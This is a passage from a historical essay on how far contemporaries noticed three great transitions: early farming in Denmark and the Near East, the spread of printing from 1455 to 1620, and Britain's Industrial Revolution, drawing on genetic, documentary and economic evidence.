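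Denmark has some of the best evidence. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, sequenced DNA from skeletons spanning 7,300 years. For more than four millennia the hunter-gatherers there hardly changed genetically. Then, about 5,900 years ago, farmers of largely Anatolian ancestry arrived and soon replaced most of the local population. Bone chemistry shows a switch from seafood to food from the land. The newcomers brought crops, livestock, polished flint axes and a new style of pottery. Pollen from Lake Højby shows that they cleared the old forest and that birch and hazel grew in its place.

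Dragsholm Man, whom archaeologists excavated in 1973, had hunter-gatherer ancestry but ate like a farmer and was buried with farmers' goods. He or the people who raised him had certainly noticed the incoming farmers. Others of similar ancestry survived for decades and perhaps centuries, though they left few descendants. Nobody knows whether Dragsholm Man thought his people's way of life was ending or only that he had found better food.

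Hunter-gatherers on the Danish coast may have known about farming long before it reached them. Farmers had lived to the south for about a thousand years, and axes of a foreign type at Danish sites suggest that the two groups traded. But because farming had not spread north in all that time, the hunter-gatherers could reasonably have expected it to stay where it was.

Allentoft and colleagues call the transition very abrupt, but their dates are too imprecise to show that it happened within a lifetime. The earliest person in their sample with typical farmer ancestry, a woman from a bog at Viksø, died between about 5,900 and 5,720 years ago, and the range for Dragsholm Man is nearly 300 years wide. With dates this wide, a takeover that took 20 years would look much like one that took 150. Some effects also came later, with long burial mounds appearing about a century after the first farmers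 arrived and heavy clearing beginning about 250 years after. Still, somebody on that coast saw the first strangers arrive with cattle, while the spread of non-shattering barley included no comparable event.

The newcomers had less reason to see farming itself as a turning point. They were new to Denmark, but their ancestors had grown grain for thousands of years.

### Figurines, skulls and pillars

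Some archaeologists have looked for a change in how people thought by studying what they made rather than what they ate. The best-known proposal came from the French archaeologist Jacques Cauvin. *Review of The Birth of the Gods and the Origins of Agriculture* (Cauvin, Hodder and colleagues, 2001) presents his thesis alongside responses from three reviewers. Between about 10,000 and 9500 BC, people in the Levant began to make figurines of women and bulls. Cauvin believed these represented the first gods, and he dated them several centuries before the first farming economy, which he placed at about 9000 BC. He thought that people who imagined a divine power ruling over nature came to see themselves as separate from nature and able to act on it. In *The Birth of the Gods and the Origins of Agriculture*, he contrasts food producers with the people of the Old Stone Age, who understood something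 of how plants and animals reproduce but never tried to multiply the ones they ate.

Ian Hodder agreed that symbols mattered to early farmers but doubted both halves of the argument. If people and plants grew closer over a very long time, there is no clear beginning of domestication for the figurines to precede. Allaby and colleagues have since strengthened this point by estimating that selection on barley in the southern Levant began as far back as about 20,000 BC. That date depends on an assumed starting frequency of one in 100,000, and gathering wild grasses might have had the same effect as sowing them. Hodder also saw little reason to call the figurines gods. Most have no distinctive faces, they resemble much older female figures, and Cauvin had interpreted them partly by analogy with gods worshipped thousands of years later, such as the Phoenician Baal. Gary Rollefson, another reviewer,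 complained that Cauvin took raised arms in rock art for prayer when they might be a greeting. Cauvin conceded in a postscript that he had perhaps overstressed the symbols, which he now called one face of a single revolution.

Even if he was right about the gods, the figurines would not show that people were aware of change. In his account new beliefs helped to cause farming, and people can adopt new beliefs without thinking that an age has ended. At Çatalhöyük, a large early farming settlement in Turkey, people removed the skulls of some of the dead and took plastered bulls' heads from the walls of rooms they were abandoning. Hodder interprets this as a concern with ancestors and the continuity of the family line. If Hodder is right, the villagers were stressing their ties to the past rather than a break with it. They may have felt a greater need to do so because life was changing, but people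 in a stable village might have kept skulls too.

Göbekli Tepe, a hilltop site in southeastern Turkey, presents the same difficulty. People raised large carved stone pillars there in the tenth millennium BC. Hodder counts it among several sites that show a burst of symbolic art around the beginnings of farming. The pillars are good evidence that people could organize heavy work for purposes other than food and shelter, but nobody can tell from the carvings whether the builders believed their world was changing or wanted to keep it as it was.

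### Childe's "Neolithic Revolution"

The term "Neolithic Revolution" dates from the 1930s. The Australian archaeologist V. Gordon Childe introduced the idea of prehistoric revolutions in 1934, and Frieman (2020) quotes his description of the start of agriculture as "that revolution whereby man ceased to be purely parasitic". He popularized the idea in *Man Makes Himself* in 1936. Brami (2019) traces the theory to German historical scholarship and its revolutionary structure to Marxism.

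Writers before Childe also thought farming was momentous. A Sumerian poem that survives in copies from the early second millennium BC describes a time when people did not know bread and ate grass like sheep. In 1755 Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that metalworking and agriculture had caused a "great revolution" in human life. But all these writers lived thousands of years after people in the Near East began to sow cereals.

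Childe's term has also influenced how people imagine the beginning of farming, because "revolution" suggests something a witness would have noticed, like the fall of the Bastille. The plant remains suggest a change that had enormous results but was, in the Near East, mostly too slow to see. Even with hindsight, archaeologists have disagreed about the cause. Childe thought a drying climate had made food scarce and pushed people into farming. Cauvin replied that later climate research had found no drought in that period, and some archaeologists now look instead to the Younger Dryas, a sudden cold spell near the end of the last Ice Age.

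## Written testimony: the printing press, 1455 to 1620

Unlike the first farmers, people who saw printing arrive in Europe could write down what they thought of it, and some of their dated statements survive. Johannes Gutenberg cast single letters in metal, arranged them into a page, inked them and pressed paper or parchment against them. He could then break up the page and reuse the letters. By about 1470 printers had carried the method from Mainz to Strasbourg, Cologne, Basel, Rome and several other cities.

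No historian has found a prediction of the press from before Gutenberg's time, though people had long wanted a faster way to copy. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* explains that students in Oxford, Paris and Bologna could rent popular books in sections, so several could copy the same text at once. In 1444 Procopius Waldfoghel, a goldsmith from Prague, was working in Avignon on a secret "art of writing artificially". He swore on the Gospels that it was real, easy and useful, according to C82's *Types and Type-Forms of the Fifteenth Century in France*. Johann Fust of Mainz lent Gutenberg 1,600 guilders, so he evidently expected a profit. Nothing suggests that these people, who foresaw better copying, expected it to change society.

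### The first admirers

On 12 March 1455 Aeneas Silvius Piccolomini, bishop of Siena and later pope, wrote to a Spanish cardinal about a "miraculous man" he had seen in Frankfurt the year before. Rylands Collections (2025) gives the letter in English. Piccolomini had seen loose sections of a Bible, so clean that the cardinal could read them without glasses. Witnesses told him there were 158 copies, or perhaps 180, and he doubted he could get one, because buyers had taken them all before the printers finished.

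Piccolomini therefore noticed printing almost as soon as it appeared. He opened by confirming what someone had already written to him, so the news was probably spreading. But the passage is about the quality and supply of a book, and he didn't suggest that printing would have any consequences. He had no particular reason to do so in a letter to a friend about a purchase, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thought.

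The first clear judgment that printing was very important came about sixteen years later, in a letter from Guillaume Fichet, a professor at the Sorbonne in Paris, to his former pupil Robert Gaguin. Fichet dated the letter 1 January 1472, which Martin (1991), in *Como se escribio la historia del libro*, corrects to 1471. He wrote that people had made gods of Bacchus and Ceres for teaching humanity to use wine and bread, but that Gutenberg's invention was "of a higher and diviner order" and could preserve for posterity everything that anyone said or thought. He compared the new bookmen to soldiers coming out of a Trojan Horse, because they were spreading from Germany to every part of the civilized world.

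Fichet was also promoting his own project. He and the prior of the Sorbonne, Johann Heynlin, had brought three printers to Paris in 1470, and his letter appeared in some copies of the press's second book. He may well have meant what he wrote, since he had set up the press despite the copyists' opposition, but a neutral observer might have put it more mildly.

Early writers mostly praised printing for producing more books at lower prices. Giovanni Andrea de Bussi, a bishop who edited texts for the first printers in Rome, called printing a "holy art" in 1468 and said that even the poorest could now build a library. The teacher Benedetto Brugnoli reckoned that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred could once have copied in a year. Someone could believe all this without expecting printing to change much else. Fichet went further and ranked the press above bread. In 1489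 Guiniforte Boccaccino of Pavia wrote that humanity owed the inventors of printing as much as it owed the first bakers, but neither man claimed that society had already changed.

### A friar, an archbishop and an abbot

Early critics sometimes foresaw more of the likely consequences than admirers did. Filippo de Strata was a scribe in a religious house on the Venetian island of Murano. *Litre de stampa son caliginose* (Delloso, 2015) calls him a Dominican, while History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* calls him a Benedictine. Between August 1473 and December 1474, he sent the doge, Venice's head of state, a Latin attack on the printers and begged him to suppress their presses. Printing had reached the city only in 1469, but 176 editions had already appeared there.

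Filippo complained that printers sold books so cheaply that "a true writer dies of hunger". He thought that girls would learn sinfulness from Ovid, and that men with almost no Latin would turn themselves into learned doctors in three years. Engelsberg Ideas reports that he also worried that ordinary people with a Bible in Italian would start interpreting it for themselves. He exaggerated, and he had a living to protect. But he saw that cheap books would reach people whom teachers and priests could not supervise, and he considered this a threat to the whole moral order. He had judged printing to be a major change within about nineteen years of the Gutenberg Bible.

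The authorities in Mainz came to share part of this fear. According to the University Library of Bern's *Media change*, Archbishop Berthold von Henneberg banned the translation of Greek and Latin works into German and their sale in his territory in 1485. Churchmen worried that uneducated laymen would think themselves wiser than their priests. Free Speech History's *1486-7* dates his censorship commission to 1486, so he may have acted in two steps. Cologne had introduced controls on printing in 1479, which leads Martin to observe that Rome adopted pre-publication censorship before the Reformation.

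A ban is a sign of recognition that doesn't depend on Koselleck's idea of an epoch, but it doesn't show how seriously the authorities took printing. Bishops had restricted translations of scripture long before anyone could print them, so Berthold may have seen an old problem that had grown worse.

Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim in Germany, is the most misleading witness of the three. In 1492 he wrote *In Praise of Scribes*, urging monks to keep copying by hand. In a passage translated in History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage*, he argued that writing on parchment would last a thousand years, but a paper book would last two hundred at most. Many paper copies of the Gutenberg Bible have lasted more than 550 years.

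Trithemius, often presented as an enemy of progress, had his treatise *De laude scriptorum* printed in Mainz in 1494. *Édition, traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème* (Benecchi, 2024) finds that the printer, Peter von Friedberg, produced 53 editions, 19 of them works by Trithemius. The abbot built up his monastery's library from 48 books to about two thousand. *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing* (Brann, 1979) counts him among the most vigorous advocates of printing in the Renaissance. That seems closer to the truth, because the treatise is mostly about monastic discipline, and he wrote it after another abbot asked for something that would keep monks at their desks. In a later chronicle he called printing a "marvelous and hitherto unheard of art" (Brann's translation, quoted by Purple Motes).

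### From Polydore Vergil to Francis Bacon

Polydore Vergil, an Italian scholar, included printing in *On Discovery* (1499), his book on the origins of things. He wrote that one man could print in a day what many could hardly write in a year. He added that books had become so plentiful that even a poor man need not go without, and that the works of the Greeks and Romans were now safe from destruction. Vergil was still praising printing as a way of copying, but he had identified a lasting consequence and was largely right.

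Luther called printing God's supreme gift for spreading the Gospel and one of the last flames to burn before the end of the world. Martin dates Luther's remark to 1521 but cites the *Table Talk*, which Luther's companions began to write down only around 1531, so the later date is safer. By then, printers in Wittenberg were producing tens of thousands of copies of Luther's works and translations of the Bible. In 1540 they celebrated the centenary of printing, which suggests that they considered its invention an event worth dating and commemorating.

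The English Protestant John Foxe had similar expectations. In his history of the martyrs, which he published in English in 1563 and greatly enlarged in 1570, he described every press as a fortress against the pope's castle in Rome. He wrote that either the pope must abolish printing and knowledge, or printing would eventually root him out.

Two later writers compared whole ages. In 1575 the French scholar Louis Le Roy published a history of the rise and decline of civilizations, in which he put printing first among the inventions of his time, ahead of the compass and artillery. In 1620 Francis Bacon listed the same three inventions in his *New Organon* and wrote that they had "changed the appearance of the whole world". He thought no empire, sect or star had had more influence on human affairs. Bacon also described something close to hindsight bias. He observed that people can't believe a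 discovery is possible until someone makes it, and then can't believe that everyone missed it for so long.

All ten witnesses had noticed printing. They differed on the other grades of recognition:

| Witness and date | Years after 1455 | Judged it large? | Saw where it was leading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccolomini, 1455 | 0 | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Fichet, 1471 | 16 | Yes | Partly: learning would spread everywhere |
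| Filippo, 1473–74 | 18–19 | Yes, as a danger | Partly: readers would escape supervision |
| Archbishop of Mainz, 1485 | 30 | Enough to restrict it | Partly: laymen would judge religion for themselves |
| Trithemius, 1492 | 37 | Not in this treatise | No |
| Vergil, 1499 | 44 | Yes, for learning | Partly: ancient texts would survive |
| Luther, 1530s | About 75–85 | Yes | Partly: it spread his message, but the world did not end |
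| Foxe, 1563–70 | 108–115 | Yes | Partly: it helped Protestants, but the papacy survived |
| Le Roy, 1575 | 120 | Yes | Little: he feared a general collapse |
| Bacon, 1620 | 165 | Yes | Mostly describing what had already happened |

The recognition lag for printing is therefore about 16 years if ranking the invention with the greatest gifts to humanity counts as recognition. If the statement has to be about a change in the world at large rather than in books, the lag is at least 75 years on this list. Bacon's sentence is probably the most famous, but using it gives a lag of 165 years, which is far too long because he was repeating a comparison that educated Europeans had been making for decades.

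### Hopes and fears that went wrong

Many churchmen hoped that printing would make Christians more uniform. Nicholas of Cusa, the cardinal whom Blumenberg placed just before the threshold of the modern age, wanted the "holy art" brought to Rome, according to his former secretary, Bussi. In 1479 the bishop of Würzburg had a breviary printed so that his clergy would all pray from the same correct text. The Franciscan preacher Bernardino da Feltre thought that print had shed so much light that people no longer had any excuse for sin.

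These hopes were reasonable, since printing could give every parish the same prayer, but it could also spread attacks on the pope. Some of the earliest surviving pieces from the Mainz presses are indulgences of 1454 and 1455, certificates that the Church issued to raise money for the defence of Cyprus. In 1517 Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, and printers spread his theses across Germany within weeks. Filippo and the archbishop of Mainz had feared that laymen would fall into error, but neither predicted the rise of rival churches supported by armies.

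Filippo's fear for scribes was right in the long run but premature. Patrons went on commissioning manuscripts for decades. The Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges became a printer, then went back to copying when his press failed. Other printers struggled too. In 1472 Bussi asked the pope to help the printers he worked for in Rome, whose house was full of unsold sheets. Engelsberg Ideas reports that of roughly a hundred printing houses active in Venice up to 1490, only 23 worked in the following decade and ten lasted to the end of the century. A sensible observer could have concluded from these failures that the business had been oversold.

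Le Roy made a different mistake. He thought civilizations rose and fell, and since his own had risen so high, he expected it to fall. He imagined foreign peoples invading Europe as the Goths and Huns had done, destroying its cities and burning its libraries. He thought printing was enormously important, but he did not conclude that it would lead to lasting growth in knowledge.

None of these witnesses predicted newspapers, scientific journals or the need for governments to win over public opinion. The first printed weekly newspaper appeared in Strasbourg in 1605, so even Bacon, writing fifteen years later, could have seen only the beginnings of the newspaper.

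### How much was there to notice?

Historians disagree about how revolutionary printing was, and so about whether these witnesses overstated or understated the change. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing was revolutionary because it did three things that scribes could not do on the same scale: it spread texts widely, gave distant readers the same text, and preserved what earlier scholars had found. Texts copied by hand tend to get worse with each copying, but a printer can correct the next edition. In 1563 the teenage astronomer Tycho Brahe could compare printed tables from rival systems and see that both had mistimed a conjunction of Jupiter and Saturn. Eisenstein thought that this ability to compare and correct helped make modern science possible, and that printing made the Reformation and the revival of ancient learning last.

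Elizabeth Eisenstein called the shift to printing an "unacknowledged revolution" because she thought modern historians had neglected it. Her *Divine Art, Infernal Machine* (2011) traces praise and abuse of the press from the fifteenth century onwards, and this material makes it hard to argue that contemporaries were indifferent.

Adrian Johns attacked Eisenstein's central idea in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), denying that print was reliable by nature. Pirates reprinted books without permission, and workmen corrected pages partway through a run, so copies of the same edition differed. Readers could trust a printed text only after printers, booksellers and scholars had spent generations building rules and reputations. Anthony Grafton had already objected in a 1980 review that Eisenstein made the break with manuscript culture too sharp. Eisenstein replied in 2002 that Johns had drawn most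 of his evidence from seventeenth-century England, long after the shift she was describing.

The early witnesses partly support Johns. Piccolomini thought the Bible he saw was free of errors, but in 1470 Archbishop Niccolò Perotti complained that printed books were so inaccurate that it would have been better never to print them. In 1471 a printer in Bologna issued a very faulty Ovid, which drove a better edition off the market because the faulty one came out first. Fichet's claim that printers worked "correctly" was therefore partly a hope. If Johns is right, printing did not yet have the dependable accuracy that early admirers praised, so no witness could have noticed it.

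Neither account gives reason to doubt that books became far more numerous and cheaper, and people at the time could see both changes in the street. The New York Academy of Medicine's *The Culture of Venetian Print* quotes someone who found early sixteenth-century Venice so full of books that sellers thrust them on passers-by "like cats in a bag". Fichet and Vergil had good evidence for their claims about abundance, but not for all their claims about accuracy.

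### Books, prices and the growth of cities

In 2009, Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated the growth in book output. For manuscripts, they started from surviving copies and adjusted for losses. For printed books, they multiplied the number of known editions by a likely print run. They estimated that Western Europe produced about 5 million manuscripts in the whole fifteenth century, about 12.6 million printed books between 1454 and 1500, and more than 200 million printed books in the sixteenth century. The figures are rough, because nobody knows most print runs or how many manuscripts have disappeared, but an error of a factor of two would still leave a large increase. Primary Sources on Copyright lists 4,346 fifteenth-century editions from Venice alone and 3,767 from Paris.

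Book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, according to figures the economist Jeremiah Dittmar used in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). In 1468, Bussi claimed that a book that once cost a hundred gold pieces now cost twenty. He had something to sell, but the four-fifths drop he described was fairly close to the fall in Dittmar's figures.

Brugnoli made a more extravagant claim, that twenty printers produced more in a month than a hundred scribes did in a year. That is 20 months of labour against 1,200, which would make each printer at least sixty times as productive as a scribe. If about twenty men took two years to print 180 Gutenberg Bibles, each man produced 4.5 Bibles a year, while a scribe might have needed a year or more to copy one. The gain on that first large book was therefore perhaps five or ten times, though later printers worked faster.

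Dittmar tested whether printing had also made cities richer. Economists had found no sign of this in national figures, so he compared European cities, using population growth as a stand-in for prosperity. Between 1500 and 1600, cities that had a press by 1500 grew about 21 percentage points more than otherwise similar cities without one. The average city grew by about 30% in that period.

Dittmar found that cities with early presses had not been growing faster before printing arrived, which is evidence against the idea that printers chose cities that were going to grow anyway. The secrets of casting type spread outwards from Mainz, so a city's distance from Mainz partly determined whether it got a press early. When Dittmar used only this difference to estimate the effect of presses on growth, he still found an effect, and it was larger. The effect disappeared when he used distance from other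 cities, such as Venice or Amsterdam, instead. The method works only if distance from Mainz affected growth in no other way, which nobody can prove, so the evidence that presses increased growth is stronger than the evidence for how much.

A contemporary could not have seen this difference in growth. Suppose that two cities had 10,000 people each in 1500, and that one grew by 30% over the century and the other by 51%. The second would have grown about 0.15 percentage points faster each year, or about 15 extra people in the first year. After thirty years it would have been ahead by about 500. A single outbreak of plague could kill several times that number, few cities counted their inhabitants regularly, and one pair of cities would prove nothing. Dittmar needed data from hundreds of cities and four centuries of hindsight. As with barley in the Near East, the change was too slow to detect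 against ordinary variation, even though people in this period left written records.

### Whose words survive

The surviving praise comes mostly from men who wrote Latin and had something to gain from the press. Editors like Bussi wrote prefaces for books they wanted to sell. The claim that a press could print in a day as much as a person could write in a year was circulating by about 1470, when the poet Giovanni Antonio Campano used it in verses for a printer in Rome. Vergil used a version of it in 1499, and Le Roy used another in 1575. All three were repeating an advertisement, so their statements are not independent observations.

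Families and cities also competed for the credit. Martin describes how Johann Schoeffer, Fust's grandson, campaigned to put his own ancestors ahead of Gutenberg. Printers in Strasbourg claimed the invention for Johann Mentelin, and a later chronicle from the city alleged that a servant had stolen Mentelin's type and sold it to Gutenberg. A similar story from Haarlem credited a local inventor and blamed a dishonest servant. These stories are unreliable evidence of who invented printing, but they show that by the early sixteenth century people thought the honour worth fighting over.

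The complaints were less likely to reach later readers, because people who disliked the press were less likely to use it. Filippo's appeal to the doge survives in a manuscript in Venice, and Delloso found three more of his texts, previously unknown, in a manuscript at the University of Notre Dame. Other critics may have written texts that are lost or undiscovered. Ordinary buyers left even less evidence. Georgius and Federica de Arnsbergh bought a printed indulgence in Cologne on 27 February 1455, two weeks before Piccolomini wrote to his cardinal. The document survives in Manchester with the date of purchase, but we have no record of whether they noticed that a machine had made it.

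## Written testimony: economists, politicians and workers in the Industrial Revolution

Britain between 1760 and 1840 had a national press, regular debates in Parliament and the first writers who set out to explain economic growth. These economists were better placed than anyone to recognize an economic turning point, but the historian E. A. Wrigley (2010) argues in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that they missed it. He writes that a man in the street in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through a more important one at home. He thinks Adam Smith (1723–1790), Thomas Malthus (1766–1834) and David Ricardo (1772–1823) were equally unaware of it and "unanimous in dismissing the possibility" of such a change.

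Failing to notice a change is different from dismissing the possibility of one, which is a forecast. The evidence for the charge of dismissal is much better than the evidence for the charge of unawareness.

### Why the economists expected growth to stop

Smith, Malthus and Ricardo thought that all production needed land, labour and capital (the tools, buildings and stocks that workers use). Population growth adds labour and saving adds capital, but the amount of land is fixed. To feed more people, farmers have to plough poorer ground or put more workers on the good ground. Either way, each extra worker adds less food than the one before, a pattern known as diminishing returns.

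In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1817), Ricardo worked out what this would do to profits. Suppose that ten labourers and their families need 100 sacks of grain a year to live, and that a farmer pays them exactly that. As the population grows, farmers bring worse land into use:

| Poorest land in use | Harvest from ten labourers there | Their wages | Farmer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grade | 180 sacks | 100 | 80 |
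| Second grade | 150 sacks | 100 | 50 |
| Third grade | 120 sacks | 100 | 20 |
| Fourth grade | 100 sacks | 100 | 0 |

Profits also fall on the better land. Once farmers are working third-grade land for a profit of 20 sacks, any of them would pay up to 60 sacks in rent for a first-grade field, which still yields 180, so the landlord can charge that much. On fourth-grade land there is no profit, so nobody has a reason to invest, and Ricardo thought investment would stop some time before that point. The economy would then reach what economists call the stationary state.

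Malthus argued in 1798 that high wages would not last, because labourers who earn more than they need raise more children, and the extra workers push wages back down. Ricardo agreed that population growth would "speedily reduce the labourers to their usual consumption". He thought the outcome was permanent because of "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land". Smith had given a looser version of the argument in 1776. He thought a country that had acquired all the riches its soil, climate and position allowed would have low wages and low profits, and he believed China's wealth had been stationary for a long time.

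The supply of land limited manufacturing too. More woollen cloth required more sheep and so more pasture, more iron required more charcoal and so more woodland, and the horses that carried the goods ate oats and hay. Wrigley calls an economy of this kind "organic" because every industry competes with every other, and with people's need for food, for what plants grow each year. Ricardo said that improvements in machinery and farming checked the fall in profits from time to time, but he did not think they could do so forever.

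The argument was sound for every economy until then. Earlier periods of growth had all faded, and Wrigley thinks the most important question about the Industrial Revolution is why its growth did not.

### How coal got round the limit

In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Wrigley restates the economists' limit in terms of energy. Plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them. In an organic economy, people and draught animals got their energy from food and fodder, and almost all heat for industry came from wood, so the economy depended on that small fraction, plus a little wind and water power. Coal also came from plants, but it had built up over millions of years, and miners could extract it without taking much land from crops.

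His estimates for England and Wales show how far coal had replaced the yearly growth of plants:

| Decade | Coal (terajoules a year) | All other sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 6,930 | 58,200 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 84,000 | 84,940 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 140,810 | 90,040 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 408,680 | 108,400 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,689,100 | 146,200 | 92% |

Between the 1560s and the 1850s, energy from sources other than coal grew about two and a half times, while the population of England grew more than fivefold. The amount per person therefore fell by more than half. This was the kind of decline the economists predicted, but coal more than made up for it.

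This took a long time because coal was at first useful only for some kinds of heating. Salt makers could burn it straight away because the pan kept the smoke out of the salt, but ironmasters needed decades of trial and error because impurities in the coal spoiled the metal. Coal could not turn a wheel or lift water until engineers built steam engines, so movement depended mainly on muscle until the early eighteenth century. Wrigley estimates that making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with trees.

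When Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, coal probably already supplied more than three-fifths of the country's energy. He knew coal mattered and remarked that British manufactures had settled mainly in the coal districts because fuel was cheap there. But like Darwin at Cwm Idwal, he lacked the concept he needed. He had no way of adding up coal, oats and firewood as amounts of one thing, because physicists did not work out how much work a given amount of heat equals until the 1840s.

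The economists were right about food for longer than they were about industry, because coal could not be used to grow wheat. Ricardo proposed letting in cheap foreign grain, which would keep wages low and profits up. Parliament voted to remove the main duties on grain in 1846, more than twenty years after his death.

### What Adam Smith saw

At the Glasgow celebrations for the bicentenary of *The Wealth of Nations*, the economist Charles Kindleberger said that Adam Smith had been "totally unaware" of the technological changes going on around him. In *Was Adam Smith a Monetarist or a Keynesian?* (1984), Kindleberger recalled that the historians Asa Briggs and R. M. Hartwell had protested strongly. Richard Koebner had already argued in 1959 that Smith did not anticipate the Industrial Revolution, and Kennedy agrees in *What Industrial Revolution?* (2005) that Smith showed no sign of knowing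 about it. James Watt, who later transformed the steam engine, had an instrument workshop at Glasgow University from 1756 to 1765, and Smith was a professor there for most of those years.

In *Significance of Smith's 'Unawareness'?* Kennedy suggests that people still argue about this because those who regard Smith as the founder of the economics of capitalism dislike the idea that he did not see industrial capitalism coming. That may partly explain why the debate is heated, but it is not evidence of what Smith noticed.

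The best evidence against "totally unaware" is Smith's passage on watches. He wrote that a watch movement that cost twenty pounds in the middle of the previous century could perhaps now be bought, in better quality, for twenty shillings. Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith's Watch-Making Example* (2016) reads this as a claim that the real price may have fallen by 95%. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda checked the claim against the values of stolen watches reported in trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1685 and 1810. They found that prices fell by about 1.3% a year, or roughly 75% over a century. Smith exaggerated the fall, but he had noticed a real and sustained improvement in a complicated product.

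Smith also told a story about a boy who tied a string to the valve of an early steam engine so that it would open by itself and leave him free to play. But he did not mention Watt's improved engine or Richard Arkwright's water-powered cotton mills, the first of which opened in 1771. Leaving out Watt's engine is easy to excuse, because it first went to work at a colliery in the same week that *The Wealth of Nations* came out. Smith had less excuse for still leaving out the cotton mills in 1784, when he made large additions to the third edition.

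Ricardo must have been aware of machinery, because in 1821 he added a chapter on it to his *Principles*, admitting that he had been wrong to think it always helped workers. In his later chapter, *The classical economists* (2016), Wrigley accepts that all three men were conscious of substantial economic progress in England over the previous two centuries. They nevertheless rejected the idea that growth could continue indefinitely.

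### Cotton and steam, 1786 to 1824

Some of the first people to measure the change were workers who stood to lose from it. In 1786 woollen workers in Leeds published a petition against scribbling machines, which prepared wool for spinning. They counted 170 machines south-west of the town and reckoned that each did as much in twelve hours as ten men could do by hand. The petition is good evidence that they recognized the change, because they were trying to protect their living.

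Educated writers noticed the machines at about the same time. In 1788 the agricultural writer Arthur Young said of the woollen trade that "a revolution is in the making" (Katigbak, *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants*). A year later the journalist William Combe wrote that Arkwright's machine, which used one great water wheel to spin more than 4,000 threads at once, "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain" (Hardy, 2016, *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*). If the Industrial Revolution began in 1760, at least one writer had judged the machines very important within 29 years.

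In 1807 the poet Robert Southey made a broader claim than Combe's about manufactures. In a book that he pretended was a translation of a Spanish traveller's letters, he wrote that perhaps no kingdom had ever changed so much in so few years without a violent upheaval. His list of changes since 1760 included the doubling of London, new canals, faster travel and the steam engine, which he called "almost as great an epocha as the invention of printing". He was judging a whole society, 47 years after the conventional starting date of the Industrial Revolution. Corfield (2014), in *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions*, treats his judgment as equivalent to saying "industrial revolution".

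By 1812 Southey thought the change was mostly for the worse. He named better machinery as a chief cause of a "moral revolution" that had harmed the poorest and most numerous class. Robert Owen, who managed a large cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland, wrote in 1815 that the spread of manufactures through a country "generates a new character in its inhabitants", and he expected lasting harm unless Parliament intervened. Patrick Colquhoun, a magistrate who collected economic statistics, was delighted by the same developments. In 1814 he wrote that the progress of manufactures over the previous thirty years was almost too fast to believe, and he gave most of the credit to steam engines and textile machinery.

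None of these writers could be sure that the change would last, because Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815. Hardy explains that some people suspected wartime conditions had artificially inflated British manufacturing, and the slump after the peace seemed to prove them right. When the economy recovered in the early 1820s, people could look back over fifty years of progress and conclude that it would have happened without the wars. By then the change partly met Abbott's criterion that a turn exists only once the new course has lasted, and contemporaries were reasoning much as he recommends.

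The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament in 1822 that anyone who had left the country before 1792 and now came back would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered". William Huskisson, the minister in charge of trade, said in 1824 that he knew of nothing in the history of commerce to compare with the rise in cotton exports since 1780. In the same year both men backed a campaign to put a statue of Watt in Westminster Abbey, an honour no inventor had received before. The historian Christine MacLeod considers this campaign a crucial moment in creating the idea of an industrial revolution. Because places in the Abbey among kings and generals were scarce, the campaign is stronger evidence than the speeches that leading politicians had judged the change to be very large.

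Liverpool was right in 1822 that a returning traveller would find the country transformed, but this was weak evidence because a similar claim had been made in 1754. That year a contributor to the *Gentleman's Magazine*, whom Corfield quotes, imagined people repeating a tour of England they had made thirty years earlier. They would find themselves in "a land of enchantment", because England was no more like its former self than it was like Borneo or Madagascar. This was fifteen years before Arkwright and Watt took out their first important patents. Either the writer had sensed an earlier wave of commercial growth, or people in a prosperous country are always inclined to say that it has changed beyond recognition. Huskisson's export figures were better evidence because they were specific and checkable.

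His figures had a different weakness. Hardy points out that the story of a sudden change based on cotton and steam fits the area around Manchester much better than Birmingham, where industry was older. Contemporaries paid more attention to exports and new machines, which were easy to see and count, than to the slow movement of people into manufacturing and trade over earlier centuries. Huskisson also had a political reason to emphasize cotton, because he wanted freer trade and could cite it as an industry that had succeeded without protection. Campaigners for shorter working hours had their own reasons to focus on the mills. By the 1820s contemporaries had judged the change to be large, but many of them based that judgment on its most dramatic part.

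In 1829 the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle called his time the "Age of Machinery". He was describing how people thought as well as how they worked, because he believed they were starting to treat politics, education and religion as machines that would run properly if someone adjusted them. Andrew Ure, a chemist, toured the textile districts before writing *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835). He described the factory as a vast automaton and welcomed the discipline it imposed on its workers. Both men thought machinery was important, though they disagreed about whether it was good for people.

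### What workers remembered

Most of these witnesses owned, governed or wrote about the mills. The historian Emma Griffin read more than 350 autobiographies by working people who had lived through the period for her book *Liberty's Dawn* (2013). Life was hard and the gains were insecure, but she found striking agreement that things had improved. The writers described better wages, which reached even some unskilled men, and were glad that their grandchildren would never know the life they had led. John Bennett, a carpenter born in a village in 1787, told his children to look back at "what troublesome times we had" when he was young. He thought the working classes had never been as well off as when he was writing. An essay from AIER, an American free-market institute, quotes Griffin's findings at length.

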